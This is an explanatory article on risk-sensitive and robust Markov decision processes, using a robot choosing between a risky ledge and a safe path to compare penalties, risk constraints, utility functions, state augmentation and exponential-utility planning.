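# Risk-sensitive and robust Markov decision processes as approaches to safety under uncertain transitions

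## What is a Markov decision process, and why can maximising the average be unsafe?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices, where each action leads to the next situation with some probability. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used it mostly to manage inventories, and it is now standard in operations research, robotics and artificial intelligence. The usual aim is to find the way of acting that earns the highest total reward on average.

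Two families of methods modify that aim for safety. Risk-sensitive MDPs take the probabilities as given but change what the agent maximises, for instance by giving bad outcomes more weight. Robust MDPs still use the average but don't assume the probabilities are known exactly, so the agent plans for the worst case within a set of plausible ones.

### The parts of the model

These definitions follow the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if wheel wear affects where a robot ends up, the state must include that wear. Each move also brings a *reward*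 $r(s, a, s')$, a number that is negative when the move does harm.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest kind the agent always takes the same action in the same state; a more elaborate policy may use the whole history or pick at random. Once the policy is fixed, the agent moves through the states and collects rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and their total is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

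The *discount factor* $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts as 5.9. One can also interpret $1 - \gamma$ as the probability at each step that the process stops and gives no further reward.

The return is random, since the same policy can run into good luck or bad. The *value function* replaces that spread of possible returns with a single number per state, the expected return from there onwards. For an agent that acts as well as possible, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

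$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \,\bigr]$$

The left side is the value of state $s$. For each possible next state $s'$, the square brackets contain the immediate reward plus the value of $s'$ discounted by one step. The sum weights these amounts by the probability of each next state, which gives the average result of action $a$, and the maximum selects the action with the best average.

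Since $v$ appears on both sides, the equation does not give it directly. If every run has a last step, one can solve for $v$ by working backwards from that step. If not, one can start with any guess for $v$, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result, a method called value iteration. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the only solution. Convergence can be slow for a far-sighted agent, whose $\gamma$ is close to 1. Seven passes are enough to halve the error at $\gamma = 0.9$, but the same guarantee takes 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Grand-Clément also proves that with finitely many states and actions, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal from every starting state.

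This theory works because the average of a total is the average of its first part plus the average of the rest. An agent in state $s'$ can therefore ignore what it has earned so far and plan only for what is to come. Most other ways of summarising a random return lack this property, so the theory does not automatically apply to them.

### A robot, a ledge and a path

We will use a small example from here on. A robot has to cross two stretches of ground in sequence, taking either a ledge or a path on each. Crossing the ledge gives a reward of 10, but with probability 2% the robot falls, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the run. The path gives a reward of 6 with no risk of falling. We can leave rewards undiscounted ($\gamma = 1$) because a run lasts at most two steps.

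Start with the last stretch. The ledge is worth $0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-100) = 7.8$ on average and the path is worth 6, so the halfway point has the value 7.8. Now go back to the start. Taking the ledge there is worth $0.98 \times (10 + 7.8) + 0.02 \times (-100) = 15.44$, and taking the path is worth $6 + 7.8 = 13.8$. A *risk-neutral* robot, one that cares only about the expected return, therefore takes the ledge twice. The full set of plans looks like this:

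| Plan | Expected return | Chance of a fall | Best return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, then ledge | 15.44 | 3.96% | 20 | −100 |
| Path, then ledge | 13.80 | 2% | 16 | −94 |
| Ledge, then path | 13.68 | 2% | 16 | −100 |
| Path, then path | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

About 96 in 100 runs of the winning plan return 20, and the other four end at the bottom of the drop with −90 or −100. The expected return averages these outcomes to 15.44, which is well above 12, but no single run returns that amount. A reader cannot tell from the average alone that a fall is possible.

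Maximising the average is the right target for an operator with a thousand runs to make and cheap robots to replace, who would expect about 40 falls and a total reward of about 15,440, against 12,000 on the path. It is a poor target when a single run matters on its own. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of a medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. A patient may reasonably prefer a milder treatment with slightly worse results for the majority. Rigter also doubts that passengers or regulators would find it very reassuring that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes. The designer could raise the penalty for a fall above 100, but Rigter warns that large penalties make a reward function harder to design and its purpose harder to understand.

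The second problem is that the 2% estimate may be wrong. If the chance of a fall is $p$, the ledge's expected reward on the last stretch is $10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$, which drops below 6 once $p$ exceeds $4/110$, or about 3.6%. On the first stretch the threshold is slightly lower, about 3.4%, because an early fall also forfeits the reward from the second stretch. An error of less than two percentage points in this estimate can therefore change the best action.

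Errors of that size are easy to make. Suppose an engineer sends the robot across the ledge 100 times, counts two falls and records a 2% fall rate. If the true rate were 4%, about 23% of such sets of 100 crossings would still produce two falls or fewer. At 4%, the two-ledge plan is worth 10.98, compared with the 15.44 calculated at 2% and the 12 available on the path. The loss compared with the path is modest because the two actions are almost tied near the switching point. But at a true rate of 10%, the same plan is worth −1.9.

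Small errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in value over long runs. For example, a machine might earn 1 in every period up to and including the one in which it breaks down. If it breaks with probability 1% per period, it earns 100 on average; at 2% it earns 50. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, trace this sensitivity to the form of the value function. For a fixed policy it equals $(I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$, where $P$ is now the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, $R$ the list of expected rewards and $I$ the identity matrix. Errors in $R$ affect the value proportionally, but $P$ enters through a matrix inverse, so a small error in it can have a large effect, especially when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

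Value estimates can remain noisy even with a lot of data. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) used a mail-order firm's records in a model with only 64 states, which describe how recently and how often a customer has bought and how much they have spent. They split the records into segments of about 660,000 transitions and estimated the model separately from each. The resulting values had a standard deviation of about 6% of the value. This was still about 3% with 16 million transitions per segment, which is more data than most robots will ever have to learn from. These are errors in predicted profit under a fixed policy, and they need not change which customers should get a catalogue.

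Claims in the literature about how often such errors change the best policy are stronger than the evidence strictly supports. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) states that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a founding paper on robust MDPs by Nilim and El Ghaoui, likewise calls optimal solutions "very sensitive". The journal version, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), uses the better wording "may be very sensitive". For example, if the engineer writes down 2% and the truth is 1%, the ledge remains the right choice on both stretches. But a planner with only the estimate cannot tell whether the error changes the best policy.

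### Chance and model uncertainty

The two problems come from two kinds of uncertainty. *Chance* is the randomness that remains when the probabilities are known, such as whether the robot falls this time. *Model uncertainty* is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, such as whether the ledge has a fall rate of 2% or 4%. Much of the literature calls these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force many times, the car reaches a slightly different speed each time, which is chance. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that is model uncertainty, and weighing the car would remove it.

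More data reduces model uncertainty but not chance. The line between the two depends on the model, however. A sensor that detects loose stones on the ledge, for example, would turn some of what now counts as chance into part of the state. Badings and colleagues concede that what counts as irreducible uncertainty can become a philosophical question.

Mannor and colleagues separate chance from model uncertainty by experiment. Running the same policy many times with fixed probabilities shows the effect of chance as scatter in the returns. Estimating the probabilities many times from different samples, and computing the average return under each estimate, shows the effect of model uncertainty as scatter in those averages. Chance averages out over many runs, but model error does not. A firm with a million customers hardly notices the luck of any one of them, but if it overestimates its response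 rate, the error applies to all of them. A misjudged fall rate likewise applies to every one of a thousand robots sent over a ledge.

Risk-sensitive MDPs were first developed to deal with chance outcomes. The founding paper, Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), takes the transition probabilities as correct and replaces the expected return with a certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent values as much as the gamble it faces. Robust MDPs were developed to deal with uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Nilim and El Ghaoui observe that in many practical problems these probabilities have to be estimated from data and the estimates are far from accurate, so their planner guards against a whole set of probabilities, called the uncertainty set. A 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also identifies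 exact knowledge of the probabilities as the assumption that robust MDPs remove.

In its original form, each method does little about the problem the other addresses. Rigter points out that a standard robust MDP is neutral towards chance, because within each candidate model it still maximises the expected return. If the fall rate is known to be exactly 2%, it sends the robot over the ledge twice, just as the risk-neutral planner does. A risk-averse planner may weigh falls heavily, but it still assumes the 2% rate it was given, so if the true rate is 10% it underestimates the chance of a fall.

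This division describes the methods' origins better than it describes current research. Rigter develops algorithms that are averse to both kinds of uncertainty at once. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown transition probabilities themselves as random and apply a risk measure, a rule that turns a random quantity into one score, to the resulting expected return. This makes risk aversion a tool against model uncertainty too.

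### What safety means here

In these methods, safety means avoiding rare and severe outcomes that the model can describe. This is narrower than the everyday meaning and than the scope of safe reinforcement learning, which studies safety in agents that learn from experience. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines that field as learning to maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints, during learning as well as in use. It divides the field's methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. Risk-sensitive and robust MDPs belong mainly to the first group. They do not by themselves protect an agent that must experience a danger to learn about it, such as a robot that has to fall off a ledge several times to learn how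 dangerous it is.

These methods also can't correct a wrong reward function. If the designer forgot to include a penalty for falling, a risk-neutral robot would take the ledge on the last stretch at any fall rate below 40%, because in the model a fall would only mean missing the reward of 10. A strongly risk-averse robot might still choose the path for its certain reward of 6, but only to avoid the risk of missing the 10, since the model gives no weight to the damage from a fall. Nor can these methods account for events that have no state in the model. If the model contains neither a stone on the ledge nor a person below, the planner can't allow for the robot knocking the stone onto the person, however high a chance of falling it assumes.

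## How far can aversion to risk be written into the reward?

The easiest way to make an agent avoid danger is to attach a large penalty to every dangerous state, leaving its algorithm unchanged. Suppose the penalty for falling from the ledge is $K$ instead of 100. On the last stretch, where the chance of a fall is 2%, the ledge is worth $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02K$ on average. This is less than the path's 6 when $K$ exceeds 190, so the agent switches to the path. If the chance of a fall is 1%, $K$ must exceed 390.

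In general, the robot takes the ledge on the last stretch whenever the chance of a fall is below $4/(10 + K)$, where 4 is the difference between the two rewards. The penalty sets how much is subtracted for each fall, but how often the robot falls also depends on the rest of the model. With $K = 200$ and a 1% chance of a fall on each ledge, a robot that has ten stretches to cross instead of two takes the ledge on all ten, and has a 9.6% chance of falling at least once. A designer can work this out in advance and adjust the penalty, but only if the fall rate is known. Otherwise the designer can't tell what level of risk a given penalty will produce.

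### Limiting the probability of disaster

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, make the same objection. A high penalty generally keeps the agent away from dangerous states, but the designer does not know how large the remaining risk is and may want to limit it. They also doubt that danger belongs in the return at all. In a chemical plant, the return is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to include in it the cost of an explosion that affects human lives.

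They therefore keep the two apart. Dangerous states become *error states*, which end the run, and the *risk* $\rho^\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the probability that the run ends in one of them. To compute it, they add a second signal alongside the reward: a cost of 1 if the run hits an error state, and 0 at every other step. The total cost of a run is then either 1 or 0, so its average equals the probability of an error. This gives risk the same mathematical form as an undiscounted expected return, and the same algorithms can estimate it. The agent's problem becomes

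$$\max_{\pi} V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^\pi(s) \le \omega \ \text{ for every starting state } s,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's expected return, averaged over the starting states, and $\omega$ is the highest risk the designer will accept.

Among the four plans in the ledge example, a threshold of 2% selects the path followed by the ledge, and a threshold of 1% selects the path twice. At the 1% threshold, the robot could raise its expected return from 12 to 12.9 by tossing a coin to choose between those two plans, and its chance of a fall would be exactly 1%. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policies for such problems generally involve random choices, but they consider only policies that always take the same action in a given state, for efficiency and predictable behaviour.

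Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm builds on Q-learning, a standard method that learns from individual transitions without estimating the transition probabilities. For each state and action, Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Geibel and Wysotzki add a second estimate, $\bar{Q}(s,a)$, for the risk. The agent prefers the action with the highest $\xi Q - \bar{Q}$, where the weight $\xi$ determines how much the return counts. The algorithm starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk matters, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can find. If even that policy's risk exceeds the threshold $\omega$, the threshold cannot be met. Otherwise, the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps and relearns after each one, until the risk in some starting state exceeds $\omega$.

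In the ledge example, the robot takes the path twice until $\xi$ reaches 1/90, or about 0.0111. It then takes the path first and the ledge second, and from about 0.0119 it takes the ledge twice. The mixed plan is the best one at a threshold of 2%, but it is optimal only between these two values of $\xi$. A search in steps of 0.001 would miss it by going from 0.011 to 0.012, and would select the path twice.

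Dividing $\xi V - \rho$ by $\xi$ gives $V - \rho/\xi$, which is the original return with an extra penalty of $1/\xi$ for each error. Geibel and Wysotzki point out this equivalence for the case where return and risk have the same discount factor. At $\xi = 1/90$ the extra penalty is 90, which added to the original 100 gives the 190 calculated above. Their method thus searches automatically for the right penalty. The designer states an acceptable risk, and the algorithm measures the risk that each penalty leads to. The designer doesn't need to know the fall rate beforehand, but the agent must fall often enough, in a simulator or in reality, to measure it.

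Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a grid of 36 cells. The 11 cells along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal lies right beside them and another in the far corner. Reaching a goal earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 21%. With the risk limit $\omega$ at 13%, the policy that ignored risk had an average value of 0.46 and exceeded the limit in two cells. The minimum-risk policy stayed within the limit everywhere and had an average value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two, which also respected the limit everywhere. The search worked as intended, but there was little to gain because the average values of the two extreme policies differ by only 0.018.

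Geibel and Wysotzki's more realistic test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. Random amounts of liquid flow in over 16 time steps, and the controller chooses the outflow at each step. The reward falls with the square of the outflow's deviation from 0.8, the best rate for the column. A run ends in an error state if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. They compared their results with an earlier method by Pu Li and colleagues, which solves the problem largely analytically but needs linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. That method fixes the whole schedule of outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that does the same and another that observes the tank level and reacts to it. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training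 runs.

| Controller | Observes the tank level | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | No | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to level | Yes | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The reacting controller is clearly the best, but it has information that the others lack. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one is better at a limit of 20% and worse at 10%. The main advantage of learning is that it applies more widely. In a harder version, Geibel and Wysotzki added limits on the concentrations of two substances, which make the dynamics nonlinear, and drew the inflow concentrations from distributions with two peaks. The algorithm still found a broad range of trade-offs, though the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%. Because neural networks store the estimates in the tank problem, nobody can guarantee the learned policy's risk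 in advance, only measure it afterwards in test runs.

### What a fixed penalty cannot do

No fixed penalty for a fall makes tossing a coin between the two plans the single best choice, although it is the best policy at a risk limit of 1%. When the penalty is exactly 190, taking the path twice and taking the path and then the ledge are both worth 12, so the coin toss is also worth 12. At any other penalty, one of the two plans is better than the coin toss.

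*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Suppose the designer combines these goals into a single reward, with a fixed amount for each visit. If the reward is larger in one region, the agent never goes to the other. If the rewards are equal, a policy that ignores one region scores as well as one that divides its time properly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that even where suitable reward weights exist, they depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

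Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by letting the weights change while the agent acts. Before the run, the agent learns what to do for each combination of state and weights. During the run, the weight on a requirement rises after a period in which the agent falls short of it and drops after one in which the agent exceeds it. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and its average reward comes within a small margin of the best possible. This suits requirements on long-run averages, where the agent can make up for an early shortfall, but is less useful when a single failure, such as a robot's fall, can't be undone.

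Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general limit on *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Except in trivial cases, no such reward can rank all policies in the same order as the objective "maximise one expected return, provided that another reaches a threshold". In the trivial cases, either the threshold makes no difference, because no policy exceeds it or none falls below it, or the two returns already rank all policies identically.

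Requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is a strong demand. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward always exists if the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal and that policy always takes the same action in a given state. They ask for more because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies they might produce.

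### Can a reward express a concave utility?

So far risk has meant the probability of a particular kind of event. Economists more often describe aversion to risk with a *utility function* $u$, which gives the worth of each possible return $G$. If $u$ is concave, each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, and an agent that maximises the average of $u(G)$ will accept a lower expected return in exchange for less risk. If the designer could replace the reward $R_1$ with a reward $R_2$ whose return is $G_2 = u(G_1)$, any ordinary algorithm could be used to train this agent.

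Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. Take two Markovian rewards with the same discount factor $\gamma \ge 0.5$, and let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ now stand for infinite sequences of states and actions. If, for all such pairs,

$$G_1(\xi_1) \le G_1(\xi_2) \iff G_2(\xi_1) \le G_2(\xi_2),$$

then there are constants $a$ and $b > 0$ such that $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$ for every sequence. In other words, if the new reward puts all sequences in the same order as the old one, its return can differ from the old return only by a change of scale and a constant shift. Neither affects the choice between two gambles, so the agent remains exactly as risk-neutral as it was. This excludes all the usual risk-averse utility functions, including the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic ones.

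For a risk-averse agent, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward it has already collected. Suppose the robot's operator needs a return of 16 and has little use for more, so each unit up to 16 counts in full and each unit above it counts for a tenth. Two robots are at the halfway point, one having collected 6 on the path and the other 10 on the ledge.

The robot with 6 can reach 16 only by the ledge. The ledge has an expected utility of $0.98 \times 16 + 0.02 \times (-94) = 13.8$, against 12 for the path, so the robot should take the ledge. The robot with 10 can reach 16 safely by the path. The ledge could take it to 20, but the utility of 20 is only 16.4, so the ledge has an expected utility of $0.98 \times 16.4 + 0.02 \times (-90) \approx 14.3$. This is less than the 16 it would get from the path, so this robot should take the path.

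To reproduce the operator's utility, a new reward would have to give 10 for a successful second crossing of the ledge if the robot arrived with 6, but only 6.4 if it arrived with 10. A Markovian reward has to give the same amount in both cases because the two robots are in the same state.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that could never occur in the environment. If some sequences are impossible, a suitable reward may exist. The clearest case is an environment shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way. The state then determines the full history, including the reward collected so far, so the return can follow any utility function. Splitting the halfway point into "halfway, came by the path" and "halfway, came by the ledge" turns the ledge example into a tree, and the payments of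 10 and 6.4 then no longer conflict.

Skalse and Abate do not think this makes the idea practical, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the resulting reward would give the wrong incentives in a different one. Their objection seems right for learning in an unknown environment but is weaker for planning, where the designer already has a model. The condition $\gamma \ge 0.5$ matters little, since discount factors in practice are usually 0.9 or higher, and it may not be necessary. A more important gap is that the theorem rules out an exact match but does not show how badly an agent would do with the closest approximation. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the related question of how much an agent could lose when a single reward approximates several objectives.

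### Adding the collected reward to the state

Splitting the halfway point in two is a special case of the general method of including the reward collected so far in the state when the right action depends on it. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder develop this method for any continuous, increasing utility function, assuming bounded rewards. They trace the idea to David Kreps's work in the 1970s.

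For a run with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the construction is as follows. Replace each state $s$ by a pair $(s, y)$, where $y$ is the reward collected so far and starts at 0. After each transition, add the reward to $y$, but pay the agent nothing. At the end of the run, pay it $u(y)$. The result is an ordinary MDP in which the expected return equals the expected utility of the original return, so one can solve it by working backwards from the last step:

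$$V_0(s, y) = u(y), \qquad V_n(s, y) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{n-1}\bigl(s',\, y + r(s, a, s')\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps left. The best policy needs to know only the current state and the running total, and can forget the rest of the history.

For the robot whose operator needs 16, the value at the halfway point, as already calculated, is 13.8 if it arrives with 6 and 16 if it arrives with 10. At the start, the path has a value of 13.8 and the ledge has a value of $0.98 \times 16 + 0.02 \times (-100) = 13.68$, so the robot should take the path first and then the ledge. The risk-neutral choice, taking the ledge twice, has an expected utility of about 12.

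Discounting complicates the method because a reward of 10 adds less to the total when it comes later. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add a third variable, which starts at 1 and shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ at every step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses only one extra variable, called *stock*. After each reward $r$, the stock $c$ becomes $(c + r)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, so the agent can add them directly. However, the method requires a utility function for which multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ does not change which of two gambles is better. For runs without a last step, the paper's guarantees also require the slope of the utility function to be bounded. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, any utility function will do.

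Such an extra variable is nearly always necessary. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a result by Marthe and colleagues that, in undiscounted runs of limited length, dynamic programming on the original states alone can optimise only linear utility, which is risk-neutral, and exponential utility, where past rewards multiply the utility of future ones by a constant.

The extra variable makes the planning problem larger. If the robot has crossed 20 stretches without a fall, its total can take 21 different values, and the planner needs a separate decision for each. If rewards can be any real number, $y$ is continuous and the planner has to approximate. This is still feasible. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a neural network agent with stock to play the Atari game Pong, and the same trained agent could finish with various requested scores, depending on the stock it started with. The experiment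 tests control over the return more than safety, but it shows that the extra variable works at that scale.

The same device also makes penalties more reliable. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes the agent on runs where that cost exceeds a limit. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy in the enlarged model satisfies the original constraint. This does not guarantee that the policy gives up as little reward as possible, and a very large penalty could make the agent more cautious than the designer intended.

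### Changing how the agent learns from surprises

It is also possible to leave both the reward and the state as they are and change the learning rule. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prefer this because enlarging the state makes the problem harder and it is not always clear what to add. They start from the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between what a transition turned out to be worth and what the agent expected:

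$$d = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. Ordinary Q-learning adds a small fraction $\alpha$ of this error to $Q(s,a)$ after every transition, so good and bad surprises pull equally hard and the estimate settles at the average. Neuneier and Mihatsch change the rule to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\, \chi_\kappa(d), \qquad \chi_\kappa(d) = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\, d & \text{if } d > 0, \\ (1+\kappa)\, d & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

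The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. At 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning. A positive $\kappa$ gives bad surprises more weight, which makes the agent cautious, and a negative one makes it seek risk.

On the last stretch of the ledge, the estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

$$0.98\,(1-\kappa)(10 - Q) = 0.02\,(1+\kappa)(Q + 100).$$

For $\kappa = 0$ this gives the familiar 7.8. For $\kappa = 0.5$ it gives about 3.7, the value a risk-neutral robot would calculate if it put the chance of a fall at 5.8%. So in this example, caution towards surprises has the same effect as pessimism about the probabilities. A later paper with almost the same title, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, finds something similar for a wider class of rules, where applying a utility function to the temporal-difference error effectively transforms both the rewards and the transition probabilities.

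The robot switches to the path at a $\kappa$ of about 0.30. If the true chance of a fall is 1%, it switches only at about 0.58. As with a penalty, the designer can't tell what risk a given $\kappa$ will produce without knowing the probabilities. The method also doesn't maximise a concave utility of the total return, because $Q(s,a)$ contains no record of past rewards. The robot always gets the same recommendation halfway, whether it arrives with 6 or 10. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't apply because the method pursues a different objective, which applies caution at each step separately.

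Neuneier and Mihatsch state that this objective has exactly one solution for every $\kappa$ strictly between −1 and 1, and that the learning rule converges to it with probability one if the agent stores its estimates in a table. Convergence slows as $\kappa$ approaches −1 or 1. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the policy approaches the one with the best worst case, however improbable that worst case is.

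Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an artificial stock market. The price tends to rise, but the higher it gets, the more likely it is to crash. At each step the investor decides whether to hold stocks or cash, and switching from cash to stocks costs money. As $\kappa$ increased, the learned policies bought stocks in fewer situations. At 0.9 they bought in only five, and the pure worst-case policy never invested, which Neuneier and Mihatsch call useless in practice. They then ran three policies 10,000 times each from a starting point where a crash was likely. Policies with $\kappa$ at 0.2 and 0.4 made fewer losses than the risk-neutral one, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. The result is encouraging, but the market was a favourable test because the current price indicated how close a crash was.

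Geibel and Wysotzki tried the same method on their feed tank, where it failed. Whatever the value of $\kappa$, the agent kept the outflow at 0.8 and ignored the limits on the tank level. The reward depends only on the outflow, so this policy earns the highest possible return in every run, even when the tank overflows. A cautious agent therefore has no low returns to avoid, and any other method based only on the return would fail in the same way. To make $\kappa$ useful there, the designer would first have to add a penalty for leaving the permitted range and decide how large it should be.

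## What do risk-sensitive objectives maximise, and how are they solved?

A risk-sensitive objective scores a policy by the whole distribution of its returns, with more weight on bad returns than an average gives them. Common objectives differ in which returns count as bad and in whether an agent can still plan one step at a time, as it can with the expected return.

### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* uses an agent with utility $-e^{-\beta G}$, where $G$ is the return and $\beta > 0$ sets the degree of risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent, the sure return it values as much as the gamble, is

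$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta G}\bigr].$$

This is also called the entropic risk measure. It approaches the expected return as $\beta$ approaches 0 and the worst possible return as $\beta$ grows.

On the last ledge with $\beta = 0.01$, a successful crossing contributes $0.98\,e^{-0.1} \approx 0.887$ to the expectation and a fall contributes $0.02\,e^{1} \approx 0.054$. Their sum, 0.941, gives a certainty equivalent of 6.07, just above the path's 6, so the robot takes the ledge. At $\beta = 0.02$ the ledge's certainty equivalent is only 2.56, so the robot takes the path. The switch occurs at a $\beta$ of about 0.0103. This threshold depends on the units of the reward, so if the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, $\beta$ must be divided by 10 to keep the same behaviour.

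For small $\beta$ there is a simple approximation, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, derive from a series expansion:

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta(G) \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

The last ledge has a mean of 7.8 and a variance of about 237, so the approximation is easy to check:

| β | Exact certainty equivalent | Mean minus (β/2) × variance |
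|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| 0.01 | 6.07 | 6.61 |
| 0.02 | 2.56 | 5.43 |
| 0.05 | −25.4 | 1.87 |

The approximation fails once the agent is risk-averse enough for the fall to matter much. Variance measures only the average squared distance from the mean, while the exponential objective also depends on how skewed the distribution is, and a rare disaster makes it very skewed.

Exponential utility became popular largely because it is easy to plan with. Because $e^{-\beta(x+y)} = e^{-\beta x} e^{-\beta y}$, past reward scales the score of every remaining option equally, and the agent doesn't need to keep track of it. Let $W(s)$ be the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]$ that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Without discounting, it satisfies

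$$W(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, e^{-\beta r(s,a,s')}\, W(s'),$$

with $W = 1$ once the run is over. This is the Bellman equation with multiplication in place of addition, and a minimum because a smaller $W$ means a higher certainty equivalent.

For the two-stretch robot at $\beta = 0.01$, the ledge is the better choice at the halfway point, where $W = 0.9411$. At the start, the ledge gives $0.887 \times 0.9411 + 0.054 \approx 0.8889$ and the path gives $e^{-0.06} \times 0.9411 \approx 0.8863$, so the robot should take the path first and then the ledge. This plan has a certainty equivalent of 12.07, compared with 12 for taking the path twice and 11.78 for taking the ledge twice.

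Howard and Matheson also treat runs that never end, where the agent maximises the certainty equivalent per step. Under a fixed policy, if every state can be reached from every other, each further step in the long run multiplies $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]$ by about the same factor. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $P(s' \mid s)\,e^{-\beta r}$, and the certainty equivalent per step is $-1/\beta$ times its logarithm. *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) surveys the large theory that has developed from this observation.

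Tasks that end at an unpredictable time are harder, because the expectation of $e^{-\beta G}$ can be infinite. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step while it waits for a lift, which arrives with probability 1% at each step. Its expected return is −100. At $\beta = 0.005$ the certainty equivalent is about −138, but from $\beta \approx 0.01005$ upwards it is minus infinity. This is because the probability of a long wait shrinks by 1% with every extra step, while $e^{-\beta G}$ grows by at least enough to offset this.

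*Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which the exponential Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that each pass shrinks the largest error by a fixed factor. Su also proves that, for undiscounted total reward, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The dissertation gives several ways to compute that policy, including a form of Q-learning. This lets designers use exponential utility on tasks where a late failure should count as much as an early one.

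### How discounting changes the best policy

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the return from step $t$ onwards enters the total multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Inside the exponential, this has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with

$$\beta_t = \beta\,\gamma^t.$$

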